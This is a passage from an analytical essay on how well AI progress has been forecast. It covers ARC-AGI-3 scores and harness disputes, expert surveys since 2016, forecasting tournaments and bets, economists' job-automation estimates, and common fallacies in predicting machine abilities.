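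In March the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The ARC Prize Foundation then studied 160 runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's findings. In a game about painting, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth step that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. Models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger, and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

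The scores then rose quickly. Most of the official testing uses ARC Prize's *standard harness*. A harness is the software that feeds a model each task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. With a *provider adapter*, the provider's own system also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long histories.

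| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

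### Did the harness do the work?

Some harnesses contain much of the solution. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying people's moves. ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure the model, so it excludes anything built or trained specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

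High scores on the 25 public games are therefore weak evidence of general ability. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that a harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these games from 13.3% to 85.1%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a higher score with a harness that has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The method could well be useful elsewhere, since it is a sensible way to explore any unfamiliar system. But the newer models were released after the games and may have been trained on material about them, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out about similar results.

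The provider adapters, by contrast, contain nothing about the games. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could prove a long-standing conjecture in mathematics and still fail at simple puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the failures to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With the reasoning kept and long histories summarised, Sol finished all six levels of the painting game that Opus 4.7 had failed to beat. News reports compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which would be a fivefold gain. OpenAI's "tripled" is closer to the gain from the 13.3% that Sol had scored on the public games, so the two figures in the table may come from different sets of games.

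Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use, if the company reports them along with the cost. This seems right, because a person who forgot their reasoning after each move and had only a few notes would also play badly.

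In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that it still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

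But Constantin's title overstates the case. Sol had similar memory features in July and reached only 38.3%. The best score with the standard harness rose from 0.37% to 62.7% between March and September, so something about the models must have changed.

### Practice or adaptation?

The companies may have trained their models on similar games. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and its score of 30.2% was almost four times the previous record. Guanghan Ning keeps a private collection of interactive puzzle games called Witness and tested Opus 5 on it. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over the earlier Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. If it had become much better at exploring unfamiliar games in general, the two gains should have been similar. In one Witness game with common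 mechanics, its output described the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Ning said that this pattern fits training on games of the same kind. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less. The simplest reading is that targeted practice probably produced much of the leap, and that some of what the model learned carried over.

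The way the models play is also direct evidence of adaptation. ARC Prize observed Opus 5 translating games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections. Astra turned each new game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track it. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The games were unpublished, so it could not have memorised the answers. It could still have practised the general skill of working out small grid games, which is broader than playing any one of them but much narrower than general intelligence.

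ARC Prize's rule against special preparation covers both custom harnesses and training on lookalike games. A harness is easy to inspect, but outsiders can't see what a company put into its training data. Private tests such as Witness are the best check available, and they would be more informative if they had many more games and included results for Astra and its successors.

Chollet defines efficiency as skill relative to everything the system already knew and everything it has seen. The action score counts only the moves a model makes during the game, and ignores the enormous amount of text and practice the model was trained on beforehand. A model could therefore match people on every game and still be a much less efficient learner than they are. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC-AGI can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency,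 even when only easily measured resources are counted.

### What would change Chollet's mind?

In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a model that solved 80% of ARC-AGI-1 would be AGI. He answered that it quite possibly would, as long as nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test. He added that anyone who generated hundreds of millions of similar puzzles could get a high score by brute force.

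o3 passed 80% six months later, but it was debatable whether it had met that condition, because OpenAI had used the practice puzzles. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said that o3 was not AGI. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can still devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a much stricter standard than 80% on one test. AI clearly doesn't meet it yet if physical work counts, since no robot can walk into a stranger's kitchen and cook dinner.

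He was more specific about ARC-AGI-3. In the spring of 2026, when every model scored below 1%, he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within six months. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A near-perfect score on one family of games can be real progress towards AGI without meeting that definition.

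Since 2024, Chollet's criterion has been whether anyone can still find such tasks, so it would be unfair to call each new version a moved goalpost. But under that criterion, no single version is a test that only general intelligence can pass. Each version shows a gap between people and the AI of its time, and loses its value once developers close that gap by any means.

With ARC-AGI-2 nearly solved, the Foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will require new ideas, whereas the earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones. Ordinary people may not find that easy, in which case a low score would no longer show the kind of gap that Chollet described in 2024. Both a competent office clerk and an equally versatile machine could fail the test.

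## How accurate have surveys, tournaments and job studies been?

The predictions people remember are a biased sample of those made. Since 2016, researchers have also asked large groups to forecast fixed lists of tasks, and scored the answers later. These groups predicted fairly well how much AI would achieve within a few years, but were much worse at predicting which tasks it would master first. Most of them badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Economists' studies of which jobs machines could do are harder to score, because employers may keep people in a job long after a machine could do it.

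### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in the spring of 2016, and 352 researchers replied. They estimated when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a task would be feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The group's median forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

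By these medians, AI would translate as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, write a good high-school essay by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, do a shop assistant's job by 2031, write a bestseller by 2049 and do a surgeon's job by 2053. The last four dates are still ahead. The table shows some tasks whose predicted dates have passed or that machines managed early. Its outcomes up to early 2023 follow Alexander's grading in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

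| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | Not yet by early 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not yet by early 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Not yet by early 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
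| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | 2022 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About 2024 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026, for the most part |

The two mathematical forecasts were wrong by decades. One was about the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best student had scored 90. It is slightly less clear whether AI has done the other task. OpenAI's models settled a series of major open problems in 2026, but people had posed those problems, and the survey also required the machine to come up with the theorems.

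The missed deadlines for games are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look. A task counted as "feasible" even if no laboratory chose to do it, and few companies had much reason to spend money on Angry Birds, so some of these games may have been feasible by the predicted dates. Laundry is a better example of overconfidence, since many people have wanted a robot that could do it.

### Did the experts know which tasks would come first?

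Levermore (2023) scored all 32 forecasts as of February 2023. He judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. He then calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ that the forecasters gave to an event and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

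Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, or to arrive one and a half times as fast, so they judged the overall pace well.

Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, which gave a worse score of 0.31, and took this as a sign that the experts had some idea of which areas would advance fastest. But a forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, matching the nine out of 32 that AI had achieved, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts' 0.21. The experts probably deserve a slightly better score than that, because Levermore's method rounds many of their forecasts down. Even so, most of their success came from predicting roughly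 how many tasks AI would achieve. Of the eight tasks they had given at least an even chance by then, AI had achieved only four.

The survey team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different respondents. This time the forecasts were poor. According to Alexander, nine of the listed tasks had become feasible by the time he graded the forecasts, all earlier than the new median forecasts. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened when the experts replied. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which the experts expected tasks to become feasible had almost no correlation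 with the actual order.

Alexander suggests that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something that seems fairly hard, rather than forecasting a particular date. They would give the same number whenever anyone asked. Six years passed between the two surveys, and the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the shift expected if everyone had kept to the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky that its usual numbers happened to fit.

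He also slightly overstates the 2016 group's accuracy. He praises it for predicting essays in exactly 2023, but this is the median only for respondents who named a year. Combining both ways of asking gives 2026. The 2022 group did improve on one important point by moving the Putnam forecast from the middle of the century to 2027, only two years too late.

### Why "all tasks" and "all jobs" got different dates

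The surveys also covered AI in general. One group of respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compare the answers with those from their third survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That survey was taken by 2,778 researchers in October 2023.

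| Survey | Even chance of machines doing all tasks | Even chance of machines doing all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but groups randomly drawn from the same population should not disagree by 70 years.

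Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but offer several possibilities. People asked about occupations first had to estimate when four specific ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then name one they thought would be among the last. Picturing the hardest case may well have led them to give later dates than people who were picturing an ordinary task. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, like their own. Respondents in 2016 likewise expected machines to replace surgeons several decades before AI researchers.

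Another possibility is that respondents took "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced their staff, even though the instructions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written for specialists, describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents typically spent about 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire and could easily have read the question the same way.

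Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023, people asked to name the year when machines would have an even chance of being able to do all tasks chose one 17 years away. The answers of people asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 averages over both groups. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave 2060 for a similar question, so the date barely moved for six years and then became 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Most respondents probably had no worked-out view of when machines would match people at everything, and their answers are poor evidence about any particular decade.

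### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Surveys give people little reason to think hard. Forecasting tournaments give them more, because participants explain their reasoning, argue with one another and know their forecasts will be scored. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, including experts on AI and other dangers and *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record on short-term political and economic questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

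One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. But the tournament also included three tests of language models, on mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, and the models did better than both groups expected on all three. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

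Over all 38 questions that have come due, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, though the superforecasters were less so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Doubting that a technology will improve quickly is a sensible habit, but it made forecasts about AI less accurate even though it helped with hydrogen. Individuals in both groups also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

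In November 2021, two writers on AI risk forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, with reputation at stake but no money. He proposed that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky should gain one "bit" of credit, which would double the weight of Yudkowsky's opinion relative to his own, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. Christiano later conceded the bet.

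Yudkowsky's win is modest, because he too thought failure much more likely than success. In the comments on the post, one person said 30%, and another had just bet a play-money prediction market down from 58% to 40%. Anyone who followed that market would have beaten all the named forecasters, although a market on a single question can also be right by luck.

The reasons they gave are more informative than the numbers. Christiano thought a machine might win gold in a year with convenient problems, since existing methods could already handle much of the geometry and many of the inequalities. He therefore gave only a 4% chance to a machine solving the contest's hardest problem. A commenter who had served on the jury of another mathematical olympiad agreed that a collection of special-purpose solvers might be enough for gold, and thought the gap between the two probabilities should be even bigger.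 The systems that won gold in 2025, as expected, failed to solve that year's hardest problem, but the general models among them won without the special-purpose methods that the discussion had led people to expect.

### Newer forecasts

People who follow AI closely and expect rapid progress have done better at predicting test scores. At the start of 2025, 421 of them forecast end-of-year results, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, they expected 40% and the best model reached 40.7%. They slightly overestimated scores for fixing bugs in real software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated scores in cybersecurity contests (62% forecast, 82% actual).

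Their revenue forecasts were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire, but many respondents had also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even these respondents, who were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, underestimated how quickly customers would adopt it, so forecasts of adoption are not always too optimistic.

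Broader panels of experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one batch of these problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later batches may be harder.

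Another question was about the longest software task that an AI can complete four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had closed, on 8 May, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

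The biggest miss was again in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after the panel's report came out.

The same experts have not moved their long-range forecasts nearly as far. In the spring of 2026 their median date for AGI was 2050. AGI here meant a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every job that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An expert could expect faster progress on tests and still think that meeting such a demanding definition is far off. But the panel's forecasts that can already be checked have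 tended to be too late, which is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late as well.

### The ten-task bet

A bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, published on 30 December 2024, is more relevant to the question of generality. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Brundage had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult can do or learn, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Others are professional work, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest include Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

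Ten separate narrow systems would not count. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, and the judges should decide whether a task is feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so Brundage could win the bet with a system that still can't do much of what people do for a living.

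If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025, before the advances of the following two years.

The bet is still open, with just over a year to run. The mathematical task, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks within reach after the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The open problems that OpenAI's models solved in 2026 are the best candidates for a great discovery, if the judges count mathematics as science. The books and screenplays will probably decide the bet. Brundage can still win if two of the ten tasks fail, but no more, so if the judges reject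 both the books and the screenplays, the other eight must all succeed. There is no agreed test for whether a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer, so the outcome may depend as much on the judges' taste as on what the machines can do.

### How economists classified jobs

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who doubted that a computer could make a left turn across traffic, had set out the underlying theory with David Autor in 2003. They called a task *routine* if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They used the US government's descriptions of occupations to score each job on measures such as the mathematics it requires, how much planning and managing it involves, and whether it means working to fixed standards. They classed bookkeeping and repetitive assembly as routine, but not medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people or driving a truck. Routine work declined in the United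 States between 1960 and 1998, most of all in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

This was a good account of what computers had done, but it was a good guide to what they would do next only as long as people had to write the rules. Machine learning removed that requirement, and AI now does well at several of the paper's examples of non-routine work.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne tried to account for machine learning in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They proposed three "bottlenecks", kinds of work that would remain hard to automate: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence. At a workshop with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine features of each job, such as manual dexterity, originality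 and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what machines could do, not predicting job losses, but newspapers often reported the 47% as a forecast. The estimate also treated each occupation as a single unit, although two people with the same job title may do quite different things. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn reworked it using a survey of individual workers' tasks, and found that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

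Frey and Osborne's ranking has also been inaccurate in places. Their model gave mathematicians a 4.7% chance of being automatable and groundskeepers 95%. By the end of 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis with one mathematician's help, while robots that could look after an ordinary garden were still rare. Handling objects has largely remained a bottleneck, as they predicted, but their model gave it too little weight for groundskeepers. Creativity has been much less of a bottleneck, at least for proofs and programs.

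Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked a narrower question in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They called a task *exposed* if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted thousands of tasks into those that a model could speed up by itself ($E_1$), those that would also need extra software built around the model ($E_2$), and the rest. Their middle estimate for an occupation counts the second group at half weight, with $E_1$ and $E_2$ standing for shares of its tasks:

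$$\beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2$$

An occupation with 20% of its tasks in the first group and 40% in the second therefore scores 0.4. They estimated that about 80% of American workers were in jobs with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in jobs with at least half exposed. By the raters' broadest measure, every task of a mathematician was exposed. That rating fits the events of 2026 far better than 4.7% does. But a task that takes half as long still needs a worker, and we can't tell from exposure alone whether employers will hire fewer people or get more done.

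### What has happened to employment

If exposure scores are useful, jobs with high scores should have changed more than others. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement across the workforce. This pattern would make sense if AI can do the simple, well-defined work that firms give to beginners but not yet the work that relies on experience, or if employers find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people.

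Statistics Canada looked for the same effect and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were getting fewer jobs, but this was also true in occupations with little exposure to AI. A weak economy can hit beginners hardest, so researchers have to compare exposed occupations with others before they can attribute a fall in jobs to AI. The American study does make this comparison, and the two countries may differ. The evidence that AI has reduced young people's employment is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence that AI can do many of the tasks in their jobs.

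Call centres are a useful test because nearly every method identified their work as susceptible to automation. Autor, Levy and Murnane used repetitive customer service as an example of routine work, and Frey and Osborne estimated a 99% probability that telemarketers' work could be automated. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as human operators by 2024. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, after growing for more than a decade. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

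The forecasts got the direction right, but after almost three years about 95% of the jobs are still there. Employers may be slow to adopt the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, citing driverless taxis, which have to deal with one city's regulations after another. Or chatbots may answer common questions but still fail on unusual ones, in which case the forecasters overestimated the technology. Employment figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving the same random sample of real calls to a machine and an experienced operator, and having customers judge the results, would show how much of the delay comes from the technology.

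## Why do these predictions fail, and does any rule do better?

The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the overall pace of AI well but were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first. General optimism or pessimism would shift all the dates in one direction without changing their order, so the errors in order suggest that people misjudge what makes a task hard for a machine. Four mistakes explain much of this, and several researchers have proposed rules that avoid them by ignoring how much intelligence a task seems to require.

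### Four mistakes

A machine that is good at one task may lack other skills that people good at that task have. People who play chess well can also hold a conversation and recognise a cup, so it is natural to expect the same of a machine, as Hofstadter did when he supposed that a champion chess program might rather talk about poetry. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI, which Chollet quotes, encourages this mistake because it covers any task that "would require intelligence if done by humans". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* explains that people call the abilities of current models "jagged" because a model may do some tasks very easily and fail at others that seem equally hard to us. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives an example from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Models that are superb at code and mathematics can give foolish advice about whether to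 walk to a car wash 50 metres away, apparently because they don't account for the car having to get there too.

People also judge a task by how much effort it takes them, which is why Papert could hope that a machine would recognise cups by the end of a summer. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Herbert Simon's claim that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time you need to recognise your mother. On that view, recognising her only comes before the interesting part. Minsky came to think the opposite, that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Moravec explained his paradox in much the same way.

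Forecasters who see how much a task involves may still imagine only the human way of doing it. Bar-Hillel concluded that no imaginable program could translate well, but he had shown only that nobody could write down all the knowledge a translator needs. According to Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, by 2005 Google was translating Arabic and Chinese with the help of more than 1.8 trillion words and word fragments from news and web pages. A collection of that size would have been hard to foresee in 1960.

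The remaining mistake is to describe a task loosely, as people did with reading, and then score it with a narrow test. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a program has to mark the words in a passage that answer a question. When programs outscored the online workers who had set the human standard, news outlets reported that computers were becoming better readers than people. But Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already found in 2017 that adding irrelevant sentences to a passage could make programs answer wrongly. For one question whose answer was the quarterback John Elway, they added a sentence about an invented player in a different game. Marcus reports in *Deep Learning* that such additions cut the average accuracy of 16 models from 75% to 36%. The programs' high scores would have seemed to refute the claim that reading requires general intelligence, even though the test hardly measured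 reading.

### The AI effect

The AI historian Pamela McCorduck complained of a different mistake, which critics make after a machine succeeds. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, she said "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". People now call this the AI effect.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler had put it more briefly in about 1970. He is usually quoted as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but in *CV* he corrects this to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His remark was about how people see themselves rather than what we call a field of research. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. If we took his remark as a definition, every task would require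 intelligence until a machine did it, and no machine could provide evidence about whether a task requires intelligence.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, tested whether people adjust their idea of humanity in this way. They had noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo's victories, the conversation tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their method. The psychologists listed ten attributes that people share with AI, including logic, language and recognising faces, and ten that they considered distinctively human, including humour, morality and love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly so on the shared ones.

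About 800 other people took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about what makes trees remarkable. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

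The researchers had also expected readers to see the attributes that people share with AI as less essential to being human, but the readers didn't. They considered logic just as essential after reading an article about machines that use it. McCorduck's critics, by contrast, stopped counting checkers as thinking once a machine could play it. The researchers also asked readers about being human, not about being intelligent. The experiments therefore support Tesler's account of the motive better than McCorduck's account of the behaviour.

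It is also unclear whether the result would be the same today. Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened. People may also react differently if machines come to seem emotional as well as logical. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, when a machine showed social and emotional abilities, participants credited it with a humanlike mind and then saw real people as less human.

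### When is it fair to change the test?

Critics who change their minds after a machine succeeds may have learned something. Dropping chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue was an honest correction because, as Chollet argues, skill at chess indicates general ability in people but not in machines.

An honest correction names a testable ability the machine lacks. Ernest Davis did this when he pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't explain what checkmate is. Another example is the rule that a Winograd schema counts as solved only if a model gets both versions right. Monin describes the less respectable reaction of calling each new advance "just mimicry and pattern matching". People learn by imitation too, so a critic who says this still has to explain what else people do and how we could tell if a machine did it.

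Some of these disputes are only about words. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes a dinner with a friend who was impressed by language models but sure that they weren't intelligent. It argues that common usage settles what "intelligent" means, as it does for "water", which is also surprisingly vague. That seems right, so people may change how they use the word without making an error. But the change doesn't help an employer find out whether a narrow program can do a job.

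### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is mainly concerned with overconfidence. Her paper lists four fallacies, including the belief that what is easy for people will be easy for machines.

Another reason these predictions fail is the belief that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that every success brings general AI closer. Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

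Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for labels that imply what a researcher ought to prove. In 1976, McDermott complained about programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applies the same criticism to the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. The last fallacy she describes is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on the body.

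Deep Blue is a good example of a false first step, since its search method didn't help with language. But Mitchell's examples also include a description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", which looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2021. Later language models, built on the same approach, have passed a version of the Turing test and solved open problems in mathematics. Whether a success is a step towards anything depends on how well its method works for other tasks, which we can't learn from the success alone. The mathematical results also show that a system can do very abstract thinking without a body, though they don't show that it could learn everything people know without one.

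### One second of thought

Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, gave business executives a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016). If an ordinary person could do a mental task with "less than one second of thought", he wrote, AI could probably take it over immediately or soon. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. He was describing programs that learn from inputs paired with the right outputs, and he warned that they needed a great many such pairs. A speech recogniser, for instance, required tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

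Mitchell thinks this repeats Simon's mistake, because a second of unconscious thought can draw on a great deal of knowledge. For example, a police officer stopped a Waymo car, but it rolled forward once traffic hid the officer. Ng partly anticipated such problems when he noted that quick tasks are often part of a larger process.

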